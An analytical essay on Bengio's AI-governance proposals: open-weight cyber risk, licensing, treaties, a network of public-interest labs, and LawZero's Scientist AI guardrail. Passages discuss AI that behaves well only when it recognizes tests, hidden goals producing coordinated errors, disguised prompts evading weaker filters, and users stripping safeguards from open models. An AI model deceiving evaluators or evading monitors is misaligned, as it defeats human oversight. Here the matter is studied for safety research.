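On this evidence, GLM-5.3 adds significant risk for hospitals that are slow to update their software, and probably much less for well-defended organizations. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason for caution, but Fasano and colleagues also cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk to be low, which was reasonable for the models of the time.

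The result depends heavily on what the tester counts as already available. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the American AI developer Thinking Machines Lab describes how it tested its open model Inkling before release. The company ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organizations early access, and retrained the model to see how dangerous it could become. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It considered this finding necessary but not sufficient, because a model with no new dangerous abilities can still make existing ones easier to use.

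Repeating the test also creates a problem, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next and a series of small increases can pass one at a time. If five releases each raised the number of successful attacks by 10%, the total would rise by 61% (1.1^5 = 1.61). A regulator could avoid this by measuring each release against what was available on a fixed date, but a developer would then fairly object that withholding its model would not take away anything criminals can already download.

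### Where Bengio agrees with his critics

Bengio sees benefits as well as dangers in open weights. In his 2024 essay on objections to AI safety, he wrote that publishing current systems was plausibly more beneficial than harmful to safety, because it let academics study them. He repeated the point in a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, adding that his research group uses open models and that openness helps share power. A 2025 paper he co-wrote, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, sets out 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of such models and calls for more openness about research methods and evaluations.

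Bengio's disagreement is about future models and who decides whether to publish them. He compares a sufficiently capable model to the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, which most people would not want published. He thinks elected governments, rather than chief executives, should decide where to draw the line. The principle is persuasive, but it doesn't settle where that line should be. A virus also has few uses for ordinary people, whereas the same AI model may help both attackers and defenders find security flaws.

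He also argues that good people's AI systems may not defeat those of bad people, even if they outnumber them, when attackers have the advantage of surprise. A pathogen can spread for some time before anyone identifies it, and defenders then have to develop and produce a treatment. In the talk, Bengio adds that someone who wanted humanity to disappear could simply instruct a powerful open model to pursue that goal. The argument is strongest for biology. In computer security, defenders can sometimes fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, if they have the better model for a while.

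Bengio argues that publishing weights would not solve the problem of concentrated power, since few organizations could afford to train the most advanced systems anyway. He would require those organizations to put outsiders on their boards and disclose what their systems can do. Trusted researchers could examine a model under technical controls that stop them from copying it. This would replace some of the scrutiny that open weights provide, but little of the independence. Researchers would need permission, which could be withdrawn, and small businesses would get nothing from the arrangement.

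By April 2026 Bengio was more worried about open models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, reports his warning that they could ultimately be more dangerous than powerful closed models such as Mythos, because users can remove the safeguards. Yet he also objected to Anthropic deciding alone which companies could use Mythos to protect themselves. "What about all the companies and all the countries that didn't get access?" he asked. The open-source critics make a similar complaint, although Bengio wants a public agency to decide who gets access.

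### What an American license could do alone

Even a well-designed American license would not bind developers in China, and they now publish many of the best open models. The most capable models remain closed. All of the top eight on one leaderboard were closed in October 2026, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But the open ones are not far behind:

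- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model, released in June 2026, with earlier American ones. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before, and its hacking ability to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, put the best open model four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

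*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), an article in The Record, describes a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs found that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs want to keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

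Bengio's license would have the opposite effect if its threshold were low enough to cover those American alternatives. A threshold above every existing open model would restrict none of them for now, but at the current pace Chinese open models would cross it within months after the licensed closed models did. The government could then punish American companies for running the Chinese models without a license and order American websites to stop hosting them. Legitimate companies would probably comply, but a criminal gang could download a copy from a server abroad.

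China's own draft rules would not close the gap. On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The rules would let China's government hold back future releases, but so far it has shown little intention of doing so. Chinese developers have shown some concern about the danger. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model.

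A national license could still give defenders time. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues report. About four months later, Z.ai released an open model with the same kind of ability. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the model as soon as defenders did. A license would require such a delay from every American developer, which would help if defenders use the time. It would also cover dangerous models that companies never release, like those that attacked Hugging Face. But it could not keep an ability scarce for long, and the head start is shrinking.

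### Global standards, a treaty and an agency

Bengio has never claimed that one country could do this alone. In a Bloomberg podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, he said that a model designed in one country can help someone in a second attack a third. In his comments to the National AI Advisory Committee, he said the first step should be talks with China on shared principles for managing AI risks. Each side would also commit not to use powerful AI to attack or destabilize the other.

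In his testimony, Bengio also proposes that an international body set minimum safety standards, national regulators enforce them, and countries use "commercial barriers" to press others to comply. A treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would standardize rules on access, security and safety worldwide.

Trade barriers work best against companies that need foreign customers. A country could refuse to buy AI services from a developer that published a dangerous model, or stop selling it chips. This would matter to a company like Z.ai if it wanted to sell abroad, but less to a developer that a government supports for strategic reasons. Trade barriers also cannot stop people from downloading the model, because free downloads do not go through customs.

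The nuclear comparison has a similar weakness. IAEA inspectors can account for uranium because it is a physical material that is hard to produce and cannot be copied. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and an agency could plausibly monitor the data centers that hold them. It could also check a model before release, but it could not count the copies made afterwards. A treaty would therefore have to stop countries from allowing publication, and a single country outside the treaty could undo much of its effect.

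Bengio adds in the 2024 essay that poorer countries would have little reason to sign a treaty unless they shared in AI's economic benefits. This matters especially for open weights, because a free model may be the only advanced one that a university or small company there can afford. A treaty that took such models away without offering a substitute would be hard to defend.

The politics were not promising either. In September 2026, a few days before Bengio spoke to the Security Council, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). His administration had also blocked American labs from giving AISI early access to models for safety testing, and lifted the block only on 11 October.

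Two days later, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton, published an open letter with a narrower request. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Developers would at first isolate such systems from outside networks, under independent oversight. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. The signatories consider voluntary commitments inadequate, but they ask organizations to adopt strict containment now rather than wait for governments.

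LeCun did not sign. According to Reuters, he thinks the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat. That is a reasonable reading, but it gives little reason to oppose containment standards, which prevent engineering failures. Governments may find this request easier to accept than a license. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate testing and model release, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

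The scientists' proposal does not answer the objection about open weights. Containment protects the public while a developer tests a model, but once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can connect a copy to the internet. The proposed body would also need the power to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, and the American and Chinese governments would both have to accept its decisions. An incident registry could help persuade them by showing how often dangerous systems escape and what damage they do. Until they agree, an American license can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by several months at most.

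## Public-interest labs in several countries, and LawZero as a first attempt

Bengio never expected licensing to be enough. In his 2023 essay, he assumes that some countries will have weak rules, that criminals will ignore them, and that companies and armies will sometimes skimp on safety, so someone may build a rogue AI despite regulation. His "Plan B" is for public-interest labs to build defensive AI systems in advance that are more intelligent than the rogue one, because human defenders could not keep up with threats such as millions of coordinated computer viruses.

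### The network

The design has six main parts:

- Each lab is an independent nonprofit in one of several democracies, and governments provide most of the money.
- The labs have a single mission, to defend humanity against rogue AI. Their rules forbid them from using AI to seek military or economic dominance.
- They keep their defensive methods secret, along with any advances that would make AI more powerful, but share them with one another.
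- They work with national security agencies to put the defenses into use. If they come across safe applications in medicine or climate research, they pass them on to universities and companies.
- An umbrella organization sets rules and safety standards for all the labs. It may also pool their computing power and part of their funding.
- The umbrella organization coordinates with a global body that includes nondemocratic countries. Bengio suggests a link to the United Nations, so that a few rich countries do not end up with all the power.

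Bengio gives three main reasons for having several labs. If democracy collapsed in one country, other countries would have AI of comparable strength. Labs that compete a little and cooperate a lot also make faster progress, as the few labs behind the early advances in deep learning did. And if one lab created a rogue AI by accident, it would face several good AIs that were at least as capable.

The last reason is the weakest. The labs would have equally capable systems only if they shared their advances, but then a flaw in a shared training method could make all their systems go wrong together. Several good systems could also lose to a surprise attack, as Bengio later acknowledged. The first reason is stronger because it requires only that no single government control all the best systems.

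### Democracy as Bayesian reasoning

Bengio also thinks democracies are likely to make safer decisions about AI. He compares dictators to machine-learning systems trained by maximum likelihood, which use only the explanation that best fits the data. Democracies, he says, are more like Bayesian systems, which keep every plausible explanation and weight each by its probability.

Suppose a new AI passes all its safety tests. There is a 50% chance that it is safe, a 30% chance that it behaves well only because it recognizes tests, and a 20% chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability. If the chances of serious harm after release are 1%, 40% and 20% respectively, the overall risk is

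(0.5 × 0.01) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.165, or 16.5%.

A ruler who considers only the leading explanation sees a risk of 1% and releases the system.

The comparison fits some democratic institutions better than others. An election usually picks one winner, and a party with 51% of the vote does not give its opponents' beliefs 49% of the weight. Courts, legislatures and a free press do more to preserve minority views, and a dictator's advisers have good reason to hide bad news. So the analogy supports checks and balances more than it supports voting. It also raises a problem for Bengio's plan, because people cannot contribute views on research they know nothing about.

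### Secrecy and leaks

Legislatures can oversee secret work through small committees with security clearances, as the US Congress has done with intelligence agencies since the 1970s. Such committees can track spending and demand explanations, but only a leak in 2013 confirmed to the public that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A network of labs could improve on this if experts from one country had the right to inspect labs in another, because these inspectors would depend less on the government they were checking. Bengio calls for "multilateral checks and balances" but doesn't say who could inspect what.

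Sharing research among the labs makes it harder to keep secret. Suppose each lab has a 2% chance per year of losing its research to a spy or a disloyal employee. If ten labs hold the same secrets and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18% a year. The labs could limit the damage from a leak by sharing safety methods but keeping their trained models to themselves. But then one lab might pull far ahead of the others, which the network is supposed to prevent.

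### Public money without state control

Bengio rules out for-profit labs because of pressure from investors, and he is almost as wary of governments. He proposes that democracies negotiate the funding together and agree not to use the labs' work to dominate other countries or political opponents at home.

Pooling the money would make each lab less dependent on its own government. A lab funded entirely by its own government has to listen to that government's demands, whereas a lab with five equal funders would lose only a fifth of its budget if one withdrew. But the labs would also depend on governments to use the defenses they build. Many defensive tools can also be used to attack, and the lab's rules no longer control how a tool is used once a security agency has it.

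A host government also has legal power over any lab on its territory. An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could stop a public-interest lab from sharing its models with the rest of the network. The member countries would need a treaty to protect the labs from such orders, but governments rarely give up national security powers.

Free-market critics of public research object that government funding displaces private funding, as the biochemist Terence Kealey argued in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996). That seems unlikely in AI, where companies spend far more than any public lab could. The worry is fair for researchers, though, because few understand frontier models and a public lab would mostly hire them from universities and companies. A nonprofit also has no customers to show whether its work is useful. Its funders would have to judge that, and secrecy would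 make it harder. Still, customers are a poor test of protection against catastrophe, because most of the people protected never buy anything from the lab.

### Whether defensive AI would feed the race

A defensive system more intelligent than any rogue AI would be among the most powerful systems in the world. Bengio wants the labs to keep their advances secret so that companies and criminals cannot use them. A government outside the network would see a group of democracies secretly building very powerful AI with help from their security agencies, and could not verify their claim that it was for defense. China would probably speed up its own AI work in response. Inspections by the global body might reassure outsiders, but only if the labs gave up some of their secrecy.

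If the labs stayed well behind the companies, they would add little to the race, but they could not defend anyone against a rogue AI built with the companies' best methods. This is the hardest problem with the plan, though Bengio could reduce it by giving the labs narrower work, such as finding and repairing software flaws, which does not always require the most capable general system.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which Bengio wrote with Lewis Ho and colleagues, considers other designs. One is a large joint project on AI safety, comparable to the physics laboratory CERN, that would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models. According to the paper, the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies building those models, and the companies might refuse access for security or commercial reasons. A lab that trains its own models avoids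 the access problem but costs much more.

*Taking Control*, the 2023 proposal for a global cap on training, goes further than Bengio's network by making a single international consortium the only organization allowed to train models above the cap. The consortium would have no competitors, so it could take its time over safety, and only one organization would need guarding. But the plan would concentrate power more than any other discussed here, and it would work only if every country capable of building such models obeyed the cap. Bengio's network is more exposed to competition but much easier to start, because two willing countries are enough.

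### LawZero

Canada and Germany now fund LawZero, a nonprofit lab that Bengio launched in Montréal in June 2025. It reportedly started with US$30 million (McIntyre, 2025, *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents*). A grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. The lab had about 40 employees when The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* described its plans to grow to 100 within a year and eventually to well over 300.

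On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to CAN$300 million in public money to LawZero, according to LawZero's announcement (2026). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026) confirms that both countries announced an investment but gives no figure. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and to set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian data center companies, Hypertec and 5C, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

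A board of six runs the organization, as LawZero (2026) announced in January. Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs it. The other members include Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Stefan Löfven, a former Swedish prime minister, was the first member of a separate advisory council. The two bodies are supposed to protect LawZero's mission of developing AI as a global public good, and they also help raise money. None of their members represents a country, as members of a multilateral body might.

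### How Scientist AI would work

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system that would predict what is likely to happen without trying to make anything happen. LawZero says an AI acts as an agent to the extent that it has intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with as little as possible in the way of goals or ability to affect the world.

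The design starts from a theory about where unwanted goals come from. Chatbots first learn to imitate human writing, which is full of human motives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that people like, which encourages them to influence people. To avoid both problems, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a different process:

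1. Software sorts the evidence. If a brochure says that a drug is safe, the training data records that the manufacturer made this claim, not that the drug is safe. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as established facts.
2. A model called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, P(statement | data), which is the probability of the statement after taking all the data into account. A second component, the Explainer, suggests possible reasons for the manufacturer's claim, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. One of the reasons must always be that the claim is true.
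3. Developers never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. It may predict that publishing a forecast will cause a bank run, but its training score is the same whether the run happens or not.
4. Separate code, which people can audit, decides whether to release an answer or allow an action. It asks the Predictor how much the action would raise the risk of specific harms compared with doing nothing.

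Scientist AI could use the last step to supervise ordinary AI agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose the patch is for a hospital, and the Predictor estimates the chance of a serious failure at 0.1% without the patch and 1% with it. The guardrail compares the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which rise by 2.3, from −6.9 to −4.6. If the limit is an increase of 1, the system blocks the patch. On this scale, a tenfold rise in a small risk counts about the same whether the risk starts at one in a thousand or one in a million.

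### What LawZero has proved so far

The 2026 paper is theoretical. Its main result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would probably cause serious harm even with the guardrail in place:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Suppose all possible Predictors are sorted into groups by how far they are from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

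The theorem does not supply the real values, so most of the argument is about why they should be small. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require the Predictor to underestimate danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. They argue that this pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance and that training does not encourage it. If a disaster required 20 wrong answers and each had an independent 10% chance, the probability of all 20 would be 10^−20. But the errors might not be independent, since a single hidden goal inside the model could produce all of them. They reply that models with such a goal would also be rare, and that the goal would tend to show up in the Explainer's reasoning. That is plausible, but only experiments on large trained models could show whether it is true.

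The paper specifies what the software in the first step must do but provides no finished algorithm for it. The safety result does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that other people build on top of the Predictor. It also applies only to a single Predictor, and the paper leaves the interaction of several to future work. Bengio's network would need to work out how they interact, because its labs would presumably run several such systems side by side.

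*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) challenges the use of Scientist AI as a guardrail. It proves, under certain assumptions, that a filter weaker than the model it protects cannot reliably block every harmful prompt, because an attacker can disguise a request so that only the stronger model can decipher it. A filter as intelligent as the model might block them all, and Bengio's earlier work on Scientist AI accepts that a guardrail needs to be that intelligent. But the critics question why anyone would then use the untrusted model at all.

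One answer is that companies already sell AI agents and will not stop just because a safer predictor exists. A guardrail could also refuse any request it can't understand, though this would make the system somewhat less useful. It could check what an agent is about to do as well as what users ask. The objection about intelligence still matters a great deal for LawZero, because it implies that LawZero would have to keep up with the largest companies.

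### LawZero and the 2023 design

LawZero has some of the features that Bengio wanted for each lab, but few of those he wanted for the network:

| | Bengio's design in 2023 | LawZero in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | Several, in different democracies | One, in Montréal, with a Berlin office planned |
| Legal form | Independent nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Funding | Mostly public, negotiated among democracies | Up to CAN$300 million from two governments, plus private donations |
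| Mission | Defending humanity against rogue AI | Safe AI as a global public good |
| Research | Secret, but shared among the labs | Main safety argument published |
| Oversight | Umbrella organization linked to a global body | Its own board and advisory council |

If the governments pay the full amount, LawZero will easily meet the condition that most of its funding be public. At an assumed rate of 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, CAN$300 million is US$216 million, about six times what private donors had given by the time of the Gates grant. But only two governments are paying, so at least one must provide half or more of the public money, and LawZero would find it hard to refuse that government's demands.

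LawZero says it is a nonprofit so that it will be "insulated from market and government pressures", as BetaKit reports. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the investment as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms". Seven months earlier, the Canadian and German governments had named work with LawZero as a possible part of their cooperation on AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The alliance launched at the same time aims to reduce dependence on foreign technology and bring economic benefits. These aims don't imply a wish to dominate other countries, but they are national interests, which Bengio wanted to keep out of the labs. Industry has some influence too. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) accepted a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the companies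 whose systems Scientist AI might supervise.

Publishing the theory is a sensible departure from the 2023 plan. Outside researchers can look for errors in it, and it describes no working defense that an attacker could study. LawZero will face a harder choice if it builds a guardrail that companies rely on, because publishing its details could help people get around it.

Its funding is small by the standards of the industry. Amazon planned about US$220 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is about US$603 million a day, so the governments' entire commitment to LawZero would cover

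216 ÷ 603 = 0.36 days, or less than nine hours.

Amazon's total includes warehouses, as well as data centers that run other companies' work, so it overstates what the company spends on its own AI. But LawZero also has to pay salaries from its funding, which will probably have to last several years. Even ten labs with LawZero's funding would together have about 1% of what Amazon planned to spend in 2026.

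This funding is probably enough to test the theory on smaller models, but it is very unlikely to pay for a Predictor as capable as the best commercial systems. LawZero could save money by starting from an open-weights model, but that model would already have learned to imitate people, which Scientist AI is designed to avoid. If the smaller models worked, companies or governments could instead pay for a full-sized version.

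Two democracies have promised money to LawZero, a nonprofit lab with a public mission. LawZero may show whether such a lab can hire good researchers and stay independent of its funders. But it has no partner, so it can't show whether several labs would keep each other's secrets or balance each other's power. Testing that would require another government to found a second lab with its own board and computing power, and the two labs to agree on what to share.
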